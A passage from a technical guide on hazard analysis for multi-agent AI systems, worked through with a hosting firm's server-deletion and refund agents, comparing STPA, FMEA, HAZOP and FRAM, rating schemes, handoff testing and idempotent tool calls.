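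If the firm told both of them to check, each might take less care because the other is checking too, a problem Leveson and Thomas call diffusion of responsibility. It would be clearer to make one party responsible for the check and require the request to include the result, such as "backup of 4417 confirmed at 2.05 pm, 31,204 files".

In Kopeikin's study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, the earlier analysis had missed reasons why the team might produce an unsafe combination of commands. For the hosting firm, the equivalent would be an earlier analysis that listed only the deletion without a backup, and a later one that found why neither party checked the backup.

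Other studies report similar results. Johnson's *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* developed an earlier extension of STPA for parties who depend on one another's decisions. Johnson compared its results with an official hazard analysis of bringing uncrewed aircraft into military and civil flight operations, and reported additional insights into dangerous coordination failures. Bishop's *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* applied STPA-Teaming to an early design for laser links between aircraft and identified coordination flaws as well as failures of single parts.

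Leveson, who originated STPA, supervised all three theses, and Kopeikin, Johnson and Bishop each judged the results of their own analyses. There is some evidence that these problems occur in practice. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* reports that during multi-drone missions run by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, observers saw confusion over roles and mismatched intentions between operators and autonomous agents.

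### Three other techniques on the same call

For some boundaries, STPA is more than an analyst needs. They could also study the call to `delete_server` with any of three other techniques.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of parts. The analyst writes down how each part can fail and what would follow. At an interface, the parts are the things that cross it, here the server ID going out and the reply coming back. Either could be missing, garbled, duplicated or late. If the reply goes missing, the executor may call again, which does no harm unless the ID now belongs to another server. This method is quick for a well-defined interface, but it would probably miss the stale backup, because the ID and the reply are both correct and nothing has failed.

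A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what the designers intended and looks for departures from it. The method comes from the chemical industry, where a team takes each pipe in a plant and applies a set of guide words to the flow through it. The words work on a tool call too:

- No: the call never arrives, and the server runs past its closing date.
- More: the tool deletes the server and also a disk that other customers share.
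- Less: the tool deletes the server but leaves its disk, with the customer's files, for the next customer to find.
- Late: the call arrives after the firm has reused the ID.
- Other than: the tool restarts the server instead of deleting it.

The leftover disk is a useful find because the firm's list includes the exposure of private data, but the table of unsafe control actions had no entry for it. An STPA analyst could still reach it by considering how the tool might carry out a correct command badly. But guide words depend on the team's knowledge and imagination. They also apply to one flow at a time, so a team that studies only the call could miss the mutual assumption between executor and engineer.

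The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which starts from everyday work rather than from failures or deviations. The analyst describes the activities that make up this work and how each one normally varies. Each activity has six aspects. For "delete server", the input is the engineer's approval, the precondition is a confirmed backup, the resource is the executor's credentials, the control is the firm's policy, the time is the closing date and the output is a deleted server. The analyst then links the activities, so that the output of "back up server" supplies the precondition of "delete server".

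Suppose a backup takes between 10 and 40 minutes and an approval between 5 and 60 (invented figures), and on most days the backup finishes first. At the end of the month, a rush of closures slows every backup to 40 minutes, while the engineer approves each request in five to clear a long queue. Both times are within their normal range, but if the executor treats approval as the signal to delete the server, it will do so 35 minutes before the backup is ready. FRAM is good at revealing this kind of hazard, though the analyst needs to know how people really work and has no fixed checklist for judging when the analysis is complete.

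| Technique | What it is good at finding | What it tends to miss | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Commands that are unsafe in context, and their causes | Combinations of commands, unless the analyst adds STPA-Teaming | Agents or people make decisions on both sides |
| Interface FMEA | Lost, garbled, repeated or late messages | Harm in which nothing fails | The interface has a fixed format and few fields |
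| HAZOP | Departures from the intended action | Wrong assumptions that two parties share | A team who know the process well can meet for a day |
| FRAM | Normal variations that combine badly | Anything outside the activities that the analyst has described | Work depends on timing, workload and informal habits |

The published comparisons mostly favour STPA, but many of them come from its supporters. Leveson and Thomas state that in every evaluation against older methods, including FMEA and HAZOP, STPA found every scenario the older method did and many more, at much lower cost. They give no figures, and refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops on STPA. Baumgart and Punnekkat agree that STPA produces a broader list of scenarios than FMEA, and they are more open about its limits.

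Leveson and Thomas do not include FRAM among the older methods they name. Leveson (2020) discusses it in *Safety III*, in a response to Hollnagel's wider ideas about safety, but puts the word "model" in quotation marks when referring to what FRAM produces. The two camps are not neutral judges of each other.

The hosting firm could reasonably use interface FMEA for `issue_refund`, which takes a customer ID and an amount, and save STPA for deletion and approval. If the logged problems cluster at busy times, FRAM is worth trying next.

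### What the analysis costs

STPA produces a lot of entries. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, estimate that a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. They assume that each control action can be unsafe in all four ways, and that each unsafe control action has four types of loss scenario. The number of scenarios therefore grows linearly, at 16 per control action, although they call the growth exponential.

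The hosting firm's diagram might have six commands. At four unsafe control actions per command and four scenarios per action, that makes 24 unsafe control actions and 96 scenarios, which would take the analyst 16 hours at ten minutes per scenario (an invented figure). The actual counts could be higher or lower because a command doesn't always have exactly one entry in each category. For example, `delete_server` has no entry for duration but two for commands given when they shouldn't be.

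The number of pairs grows faster than the number of controllers. The planning agent, the executor and the engineer form three pairs. If the firm starts three more executors, the six controllers form 15 pairs. Kopeikin limits this growth by analysing groups at a more abstract level before going into detail. The hosting firm could treat its four identical executors as one group, then look separately at what happens when two of them pick up the same server.

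Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, cite cost and lack of expertise as reasons developers outside aviation and similar fields rarely use such methods. This seems to conflict with Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA is cheap, but both could be right. STPA might cost an airline less than its usual analysis and still be an added expense for a small software team that currently spends nothing on hazard analysis.

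An analyst can always think of one more scenario. *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, a presentation hosted by MIT, proposes a fixed structure for scenarios, with clear criteria for when to stop. The structure is meant to make documents shorter and results less dependent on the analyst. Until a team has such criteria, it can start with the commands that could cause the worst losses and stop when new scenarios no longer lead to new requirements.

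### Drafting the analysis with a language model

A language model can list hundreds of hazards in minutes. Hong and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 145 possible losses for 20 kinds of stakeholder, and the model helped them list 1,159 hazards for under two dollars. Under their supervision, the model then helped merge these into 50. They say they would not otherwise have anticipated some of them, such as sending hikers to ecologically sensitive areas.

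The merging took judgement, and the result was still uneven. One of the 50 hazards is that the system lacks a central dashboard, which is a missing feature rather than a dangerous state. Reading all 1,159 at a minute each would take more than 19 hours, so a quick draft can shift the work from writing to reviewing.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues measured quality more directly. They gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's braking system from the STPA handbook, along with lists of losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Reviewers familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions correct and useful, 6 correct but useless and 5 incorrect, and judged 49 of the scenarios correct and useful.

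The second result overstates how useful the scenarios were. The lists also contained hazards from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those, including one about a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting data. The reviewers marked all 22 as useful, but they would not help someone analysing aircraft brakes. Excluding them leaves 27 useful scenarios out of 50, or 54%. That is close to the results of two earlier studies that Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite, one of which found about half of a model's output correct and the other less than half.

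Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge that the handbook may also have been in the model's training data. Newer models may well do better than GPT-4o, but a high score on a published example would not show how they perform on a system that was not in their training data.

These figures also leave out hazards the model failed to list. Reviewers can overlook a missing entry more easily than a wrong one, and a long, fluent draft may make the analysis look finished. Raeisdanaei and colleagues argue, however, that a model can counter engineers' tendency to see what they expect. That is a good reason to use one, provided that engineers do their own analysis before reading its draft.

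The hosting firm's analyst could write the entries for `delete_server` without the model, then have the model draft the same table and compare the two. If the model misses the stale backup, the analyst knows not to rely on it for the other commands. If it finds something the analyst missed, the draft was worth the two dollars it cost.

### Analysing the drafting tool

A tool that drafts safety analyses can contribute to a loss if a firm leaves out a safeguard because of what the tool wrote. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* lists ways these tools fail, including citing safety standards that don't apply or don't exist and writing constraints too vague to test.

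The tool described in the paper limits some of these failures through ordinary software around the model. It creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. This prevents the model from skipping a combination, but it can still fill a slot with a plausible, wrong "not applicable". The tool then automatically checks for vague wording, missing links and unverified standards. If it finds errors, it blocks the PDF and email versions of the report unless an engineer overrides the block with a written reason.

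The paper uses an STPA of such tools to derive 29 rules for how they should behave. When the tool analysed its own design, a strong pair of models (Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4) recovered 26 of the 29 rules and a weaker pair recovered 15, so the choice of model matters even when the surrounding software is the same. But the test searched the output for wording associated with each rule, so it can show that a topic came up but not that the analysis was sound. An earlier test seemed to show full coverage, but repeating it under fixed settings did not.

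The hosting firm should check the drafting tool for the same four types of unsafe control action as the executor. The tool might omit a real hazard, list a false one, or deliver its analysis after the firm has changed the agents' permissions. If the tool and the agents run on the same model, they may also make the same mistakes. A model that treats "backup taken care of" as confirmation when running the executor could do the same when looking for hazards, so a person should check the entries on backups without seeing the draft.

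## Rating the hazards and testing how often they occur

The hosting firm has to rate the severity and frequency of its 96 possible loss scenarios to decide which to fix first. Severity is fairly easy to judge, since anyone at the firm can tell that destroyed data is worse than a late refund. Frequency is harder, because a new system of agents has no accident record. Safety engineers in other industries have the same problem, and some of their rating schemes need little or no data on how often software fails.

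### Three rating schemes

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Analysts who follow it rate each hazard on three scales:

- Severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure, from E0 to E4, which is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would matter, such as driving fast in traffic.
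- Controllability, from C0 to C3, which is how likely the driver or other people nearby are to avoid the harm.

A table converts the three ratings into a level from A to D, or into a note that ordinary quality control is enough. Level D requires the most rigorous development. The analyst doesn't have to estimate how often the software will fail, because exposure describes driving conditions. But the result depends heavily on how many drivers the analyst believes could keep control. A steering fault that could kill someone in everyday traffic is rated S3 and E4. If fewer than 90% of drivers could keep control, the fault is C3 and the level is D. If at least 99% could, it is C1 and the level falls to B.

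American military engineers use MIL-STD-882. The edition in force, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is Change 1 to version E. For hardware, engineers combine severity with probability. For software, they replace probability with a control category, because the history of other programs says little about how often a new one will fail. The category describes how much the software can do before someone or something else can stop it:

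1. Autonomous: the software controls something dangerous, and nobody can intervene in time.
2. Semi-autonomous: the software has control, but an independent safeguard has time to act, or an operator must respond at once to what the software displays.
3. Redundant fault-tolerant: the software gives a command that someone or something else must complete, and independent safeguards cover each hazard.
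4. Influential: the software informs an operator's decisions, but no accident follows if the operator does nothing.
5. No safety impact.

Severity and category determine how much analysis and testing the software needs. Suppose the hosting firm treats the loss of a customer's data as "critical", the second-highest of the standard's four severity levels. If the executor could delete servers unaided, it would be autonomous, and the firm would have to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code as well as test it. Because an engineer approves each deletion, the firm might claim the redundant category and skip the analysis of design and code. But that category requires independent safeguards, and an engineer whose only information comes from the executor is not one. The full analysis is also a problem, because an analyst cannot read a language model's internal numbers the way she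 can read a program's code.

FMEA, the parts-based technique, has its own score, the risk priority number. The analyst rates severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three ratings, giving a score between 1 and 1,000. A 10 for detection means that existing checks would almost certainly miss the fault.

The trouble is that these ratings are ordinal, meaning that they put things in order without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. With invented ratings, the hosting firm might get this result:

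| Hazard | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server deleted without a backup | 9 | 2 | 7 | 126 | High |
| Server still running after the closing date | 3 | 7 | 7 | 147 | Low |

If the firm followed the risk priority number, it would fix late closures before lost data. If its scale had labelled rare faults 3 instead of 2, without changing the order of the categories, the deletion would have scored 189 and come first.

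The last column comes from the action-priority tables that replaced the risk priority number in the 2019 FMEA handbook, published jointly by the American and German car industry bodies AIAG and VDA. The analyst looks up the three ratings and finds a high, medium or low priority for action, with severity counting most. This stops a frequent nuisance from outranking a rare disaster just because its ratings multiply to a larger number. The tables can't correct a bad rating, and their entries are a committee's judgement.

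Some developers of AI agents still rate risks by multiplying impact by likelihood. *For AI Developers*, guidance from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, does this in an example about a fact-checking system made of six agents, and keeps only the risks that score above 9. Impact and likelihood are each scored from 1 to 5, so a risk with the highest impact and the lowest likelihood would score 5 and be dropped. This cutoff could exclude the hosting firm's deletion without a backup.

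One of GovTech's entries shows the problem. GovTech scored the risk that an early mistake would spread from agent to agent at 3 × 2, partly because the agents could check one another, and the product was too low to keep the risk in the analysis. Yet GovTech's final review lists early false information spreading through several steps as one of the three main dangers that remain after all the safeguards.

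Ratings from one scheme do not translate into another. LaRue and Ruiz (2025), in *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, find no direct alignment between the risk levels of the car standard and the military one. But all three schemes let an analyst lower a rating because a person might step in, through controllability in the car standard, the control category in the military standard, and the detection score in FMEA.

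### Crediting a rescue in advance

Boeing's 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor on one side gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

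According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate wrongly and use its full power. It rated this hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem, counter it at once with normal control movements and follow a procedure they knew from memory. Guidance from the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

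Boeing tested the rating with pilots in a simulator, but the testers only made the tail surface move as MCAS would have, without simulating the sensor fault behind the movement. On the real flights, the same false reading also set off the stall warning that shakes the control column, along with alerts that the two sides' speed and altitude readings disagreed. The accident crews therefore had to deal with several problems at once and work out which procedure to follow first, while the simulator pilots had only one problem to solve.

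The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 nose-down commands in about six minutes before they stopped fully correcting them. The Ethiopian crew appear to have used the switches that cut off the automatic movement, but the aircraft was still badly out of balance, and the flight data suggest that the switches did not stay in the cutoff position. Recovery was possible, because another crew had the same fault on the previous flight of the same Lion Air aircraft, eventually used the switches and landed safely. But the NTSB, working from preliminary accident reports, found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. It stressed that it was not analysing the pilots' actions.

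The rating mattered because it determined how much protection the design needed. American rules forbid designs in which a single failure can lead to a catastrophic condition, but the ban does not cover major conditions. A false reading from one sensor was enough to activate MCAS. Boeing had lowered the standard the design had to meet by assuming that pilots would quickly correct the problem. The hosting firm would make the same mistake if it rated a deletion without a backup as minor because an engineer approves every deletion, and then left out the protection it would need if she approved one in error.

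### Writing down the expected response

Neogi, Graydon and colleagues explain in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that the current aerospace standard for safety assessment, ARP4761A, requires analysts to describe how they expect the crew to respond to each failure and how the failure affects the crew. After the 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked SAE, the engineering body that publishes the standard, to address these human factors in more depth. SAE committees have begun drafting reports, but the industry still has no established practice for checking whether the descriptions are right.

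The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) advises manufacturers to verify that the aircraft gives the expected warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to complete the required action in time. The analyst should consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all. Crew action can count as reducing a hazard's effects, but it can't replace proper design.

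The FAA lets the analyst assume that the crew will respond successfully if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive. This is stricter than assuming success without conditions, but the analyst can still be too optimistic. The FAA does not try to estimate how often crews make errors, because it considers such estimates unfeasible at present.

For H4, the hosting firm could write: "The engineer sees that the request contains no backup confirmation and refuses it within ten minutes. Until she replies, the executor does not delete the server." The firm can test each part of this. It should then rate the hazard twice, once assuming the engineer responds as described and once assuming she approves everything. If the second rating is much worse, the firm depends heavily on her and needs good evidence that she will respond that way.

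### When the safeguards share a record

The firm can estimate how much it depends on the engineer with a short calculation. All the figures are invented.

- The firm closes 200 servers a day, and 2% of them have no confirmed backup. That makes 4 a day.
- H1 and H2 each lose the condition "do not delete until the backup is confirmed" 5% of the time. Both keep it in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of cases, so at least one loses it in 9.75%.
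- The executor therefore asks the engineer to approve 4 × 0.0975 = 0.39 wrong deletions a day.
- The engineer misses 20% of them, which leaves 0.078 wrong deletions a day, or one about every 13 days.

The 20% figure is questionable. Perhaps the firm measured it by showing engineers requests that included the backup's status, but the 0.39 requests a day are the ones that have lost that condition. If the engineer sees only the damaged record, she can't tell that anything is missing, however careful she is. She then misses all of these requests, and the firm wrongly deletes a server every 2.6 days, five times as often as the 20% figure implies.

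The calculation requires the chance that the engineer misses the problem when it has already dropped out of the record, rather than her average miss rate across all requests, which is usually lower.

The estimate also depends on some less visible assumptions. One is that the executor obeys the condition whenever it survives both handoffs. Others are that the executor doesn't check the backup itself and that no agent restores a condition another has lost. The last two are that closures without backups are no more likely than others to have their records damaged, and that H1 and H2 lose the condition independently.

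That last assumption could easily be false, since the same badly worded ticket might confuse both agents. If H1 and H2 always failed on the same closures, only 5% of the records would lose the condition, and 0.2 wrong requests a day would reach the engineer instead of 0.39. Dependence between the two handoffs reduces the number of wrong requests because one failed handoff is enough to lose the condition. Dependence between the handoffs and the engineer increases the number of wrong deletions because the firm deletes the wrong server only if the record and the engineer both fail.

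Physical safeguards can also fail from the same cause as the systems they protect. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner whose ventilation system was supposed to clear smoke from a malfunctioning battery by opening valves. The battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the ventilation system, so the valves could not move. The FAA therefore asks analysts to look for any single event that could disable both a system and its safeguard, and warns that failures that look independent on paper may not be in practice. The hosting firm can apply this check by asking where the engineer gets her information. The approval screen is a separate safeguard if it takes the backup's status directly from the backup service, but not if it displays the executor's summary.

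### Testing a handoff

The firm can measure the 5% and the 20% instead of guessing them. It could copy the test design in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In each of the paper's invented office tasks, a policy forbids an action until a condition is met. For example, a document may not be sent until the security team has approved it. One model call reviews the full file and notes the missing approval. Another writes the handoff record. A third, which receives the record but not the full policy, chooses an action.

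At the hosting firm, the procedure might be:

1. Plant the condition. The tester creates dummy servers with no backup, puts that fact in the files and checks that the first agent notices it. If the agent never noticed, the test has found a reading error and not a handoff error. A stand-in for `delete_server` logs each call and deletes nothing.
2. Inspect the record. After each handoff, the tester saves the record and checks it against a fixed rule: does it still say that the deletion must wait for the backup? A record that merely mentions the backup fails.
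3. Inspect the final action separately. The tester notes whether the executor called the tool, ideally before learning how the record scored.
4. Change one thing at a time. The tester replays the same saved records with a different model, say, or a single added line.
5. Repeat the runs, because the same input can produce different results.

Steps 2 and 3 need separate scores because an executor can act safely on a bad record. With one light form of summarising, Sun and colleagues found that a quarter of the records had lost or weakened the condition, yet the executor never chose a forbidden action. A test that scored only the action would have passed that handoff, even though a less cautious executor might later receive the same kind of record. If a sound record were followed by a deletion, the firm should examine the executor rather than the handoff.

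Replaying saved records keeps the comparison fair. Sun and colleagues ran the same 64 records through two executor set-ups and changed only what they added to the record or told the executor. In another of their comparisons, the number of handoffs, the framing and the format all changed at once, so it can't show which of them caused the harm.

The firm should also include servers with confirmed backups in the test. Without them, an executor that refused every deletion would get a perfect score while old servers piled up.

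Testing the engineer takes more care. Boeing's simulator tests left out the other alerts that came with the fault, and the firm would repeat that error if it sent her one suspicious request on a quiet afternoon. It should tell its engineers that such tests happen, then mix dummy requests with real ones at busy and quiet times, alongside the usual alerts and messages. The results would give a miss rate for real working conditions, which the firm should calculate separately for requests with damaged records.

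### How many runs are enough

Even if the executor never wrongly deletes a server in 100 test runs, its failure rate might still be as high as 3%. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with a clean result. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p this rate is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

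| Runs with no failure | Failure rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the firm needs about 300 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the firm needs about 475 runs in total for the same claim. Waiting for real cases would be dangerous and slow. At four closures a day without a backup, 300 cases would take 75 days.

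Some goals would take too many runs to verify with this kind of test. The firm has about 1,460 closures a year without a backup. To show that it will average less than one wrong deletion a year, it would have to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,460, which would take nearly 4,400 runs of the whole chain without a failure. Testing each handoff separately and multiplying the results would take fewer runs, but the firm would have to assume that the handoffs and the engineer fail independently.

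The rule of three also requires independent runs under the same conditions. The hosting firm would learn a lot about one ticket from running it 300 times, but little about the others. For this reason, Sun and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole tasks rather than individual runs. The firm would do better to run 300 different tickets than to run ten tickets 30 times each, although a few repeats of each ticket show how much the agents vary. When the firm changes the model or its instructions, it has to start the count again.

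A period without incidents in live use is weak evidence too. If the firm wrongly deletes a server every 13 days on average, it still has about a one in three chance of getting through a fortnight without doing so.

### Whether a probability means anything here

Leveson and Thomas object to assigning probabilities to hazards that involve software or people. They argue that a probability makes sense when failures occur at random in a stable pattern, and that neither software nor people fail this way. Software with wrong requirements does the wrong thing every time the relevant circumstances arise, rather than wearing out as a metal part does. They add that such estimates can be badly wrong even for hardware. The maker of the airliner batteries had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

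Regulators who use probabilities are also cautious about them. Aviation's best-known figure is that a catastrophic failure condition should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, a limit that goes back to Concorde. The FAA explains that British regulators in the 1960s estimated about one severe accident per million flight hours and roughly attributed a tenth of these to aircraft systems. They aimed to keep system-caused accidents below one in 10 million hours, and later divided this allowance equally among an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions. The FAA still uses the resulting limit, but says that meeting it is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

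The objection applies less strongly to language models, because they can respond differently to the same input. A tester can measure how often a given model, with given instructions, loses the condition from a given set of tickets. However, the measured rate covers only the kinds of case in the test. If every test server has either a fresh backup or none, the executor could get a perfect score and still delete servers whose backups are three days old. Leveson and Thomas are therefore right that a measured rate can't certify the system as safe.

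A small test can still help the firm decide what to fix first. When Sun and colleagues left the damaged records unrepaired, the executor chose the forbidden action in 81.2% of runs. That fell to 73.4% when they restored only the name of the unmet condition, and to zero when they restored only the "stop" label. With 64 runs for each repair, the true rate with the label restored could still be nearly 5%, and perhaps higher because some runs shared a task. The results are still precise enough to show that restoring the label worked better on those tasks.

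The hosting firm can compare its own options in the same way, starting from the case in which the engineer sees only the damaged record:

| Repair | Wrong deletions per day | About one every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 2.6 days |
| Halve the losses at H1 and H2, from 5% to 2.5% each | 0.20 | 5 days |
| Show the engineer the backup service's own status | 0.078 | 13 days |
| Both | 0.040 | 25 days |

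These figures depend on invented rates, but the ranking of the two repairs is more reliable. Halving the losses at both handoffs removes about half of the wrong deletions. Showing the engineer the real status removes more, as long as she then misses fewer than about half of the wrong requests, so it ranks first whether her miss rate is 10%, 20% or 40%. A few dozen planted requests would be enough to distinguish a 20% miss rate from a 50% one, so the firm could choose between the repairs long before it could prove that either one made the system safe.

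## Handing an action to a tool

At H3, a mistake in a piece of text can become a missing server or a wrong payment. To delete a server, the executor's model picks a tool from a list of descriptions and writes the arguments, such as the server's ID. As Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, the software around the model, called the harness, turns that text into an action and turns the outcome back into text for the model to read. Each step has its own failures and defences:

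| Step | What can go wrong | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses a tool | It picks a similar tool, or relies on a misleading description | Remove tools that the task doesn't need |
| The model fills in the arguments | The format is valid but the meaning is wrong | Require a second detail that must agree with the first |
| The harness sends the request | The facts have changed since the last check | Check again at the moment of action |
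| The tool acts | It finishes only part of the job, or does something nobody can undo | Report each part separately, and make deletions reversible |
| The reply returns as text | It gets lost and a retry repeats the action, or it says "success" without saying what succeeded | Idempotency keys and explicit result states |

### Valid calls with the wrong meaning

If a customer asks to close server 4471 and the executor calls `delete_server` on 4417, a format check will pass the call, because both servers exist. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a guide to agent security risks, gives a similar example in which an agent emails the wrong "Mike" and so shares private data.

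The tool can catch such slips by requiring a second detail that must match the first. Suppose `delete_server` also requires the ticket number, looks up the customer's original request and rejects any server that isn't on it. To delete the wrong server, the executor would then have to get both numbers wrong in a way that happened to match. The tool must read the original request rather than the executor's summary, which could contain the same slip.

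Amounts need similar care. If the executor sends "4000" to `issue_refund`, meaning cents, the tool may treat the number as euros, the same kind of unit mismatch that led to the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter. Naming the argument `amount_in_cents` helps, as does having the tool reject any refund larger than the customer's last payment.

### Checks that go stale

The backup from the hazard analysis went stale when the customer changed some files. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

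In many ordinary tasks, an agent can act on information that has changed since it was read. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 office and banking tasks that need at least two tool calls, and judged that in 56 of them a later call relied on something an earlier call had read. They tried three defences with GPT-4o: rewriting the user's request, monitoring for risky pairs of calls, and merging such pairs into a single tool. Together these reduced the share of runs containing the problem from 12% to 8%. Merging the calls cut the average gap between check and action from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

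A shorter gap between the check and the write makes it less likely that another program will change something in between, but doesn't rule it out. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested the worst case by forcing such a change into the gap. Unsafe writes occurred in 45.5% of trials when the software checked before writing, the same rate as when it didn't check at all.

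The check worked once it was part of the write, so that the database rejected any change whose conditions were false at that moment. Zheng and colleagues compared two versions. One blocked the write if the record had changed at all since the agent read it, and the other blocked it only if a stated safety condition no longer held. Both prevented every unsafe write that the conditions covered, but the first also blocked 80% of the harmless cases, while the second blocked none.

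`delete_server` should therefore test that the backup is complete, that the customer has uploaded nothing since, and that the closure request still stands. Each constraint on deletion from the hazard analysis can become a condition in the tool, but this also makes omissions serious. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that their conditions did not mention, and the conditions stopped none of them. In addition, a database can test only its own records this way, and the backup's status is in another system, which is one more reason to stop the server accepting changes before the final backup.

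The harness should supply the values for these checks, because a model can miscopy them. When the check relied on a version number that the model had written into its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. None did when the harness used its own record of what the model had read. One model wrote a wrong version number in 43.7% of its proposals. The models tested were small, and larger ones may copy more reliably.

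### A refund that times out

The executor calls `issue_refund` for €40 and gets no reply for 30 seconds (the figures are invented). The request may never have arrived, the tool may have paid and the reply got lost, or the request may still be waiting in a queue. The executor sees the same silence in each case. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, judge an agent's decision by replaying it in every situation that fits what the agent saw. The same approach gives this table of what the customer receives:

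| What happened to the first request | Retry at once | Check the refund list and retry if it is empty | Retry with the same key | Give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | €40 | €40 | €40 | Nothing |
| The tool paid, but the reply got lost | €80 | €40 | €40 | €40 |
| It is still in the queue | €80 | €80 | €40 | €40 |

The key in the fourth column is an idempotency key, a label that the caller attaches to a request. An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. A tool that supports keys carries out only one request with a given key and returns the original result for any repeat. When the delayed request leaves the queue, the tool finds that its key has already been used and does not pay again.

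After a call fails, the best models usually check whether the action happened before trying again, but this doesn't always prevent duplicates. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran nine models through 25,930 simulated tasks, such as billing customers and sending announcements, and made selected calls fail. When the action had happened and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still in progress, they repeated it in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and tried again. In some runs the network delivered a single request twice, and the action happened twice in 74% of those. The agent saw no error in these runs, so it had no reason to check.

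Li also proves that checking can't solve the delayed-request problem unless someone knows how long a request can stay in progress. Suppose the executor always pays the refund within T minutes when its first request never arrived, which it can do only by sending a second request. Now suppose the first request did arrive but will take longer than T minutes to go through. Until it does, the executor sees exactly what it would see if the request had never arrived, so it also sends a second request here, and the customer gets two refunds.

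Waiting longer helps only if the delays are short. With delays of up to two hours, software that waited an hour before checking still produced duplicates in 16% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. When the services accepted keys and the software attached them, duplicates fell to 6% and the average run took a minute and a half. In Li's main comparison, offering a key on every write, with no other change, cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 delayed requests that an agent retried with the original key produced a duplicate.

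An unreliable way of checking can be worse than none. After these failures, the strongest models duplicated 13% of the writes they could not check, because they usually asked a person instead, but about 30% of the writes they could check that accepted no key. One model became less cautious when the software told it that writes would be verified before any retry. When requests were still in progress, it asked for help in 3% of runs instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%.

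The harness is a better place than the model to manage the keys. Liu and colleagues showed models a valid key alongside an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid one was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other OpenAI models chose correctly every time. The test covered only four software tasks, but if the harness attaches the key, the model doesn't have to choose.

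The hosting firm also has to decide what the key should be. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, derive it from the agent's identity, the action, its contents and a time window. That key would change if the engineer took over the closure or if the retry fell into the next window. A key based on the closure number would stay the same, so it would also prevent a double payment when the executor and the engineer each issue the refund. However, two separate refunds for one closure would need different keys. Services also don't keep keys for ever. If the payment service deletes them after 24 hours, retrying a refund on Monday that the executor left unresolved on Friday could pay the customer twice.

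In Li's simulated billing service, repeating a refund has no further effect, but the hosting firm's `issue_refund` takes a customer and an amount, so every call pays again. If it took the number of the original payment and refunded that payment in full, it could refuse a second attempt, which would remove much of the danger. Until the firm has made one of these changes, it should switch off automatic retries for the tool. In Li's tests, retries by the surrounding software cut the share of tasks completed without duplicates from 72% to 50%.

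### Partial completion and vague replies

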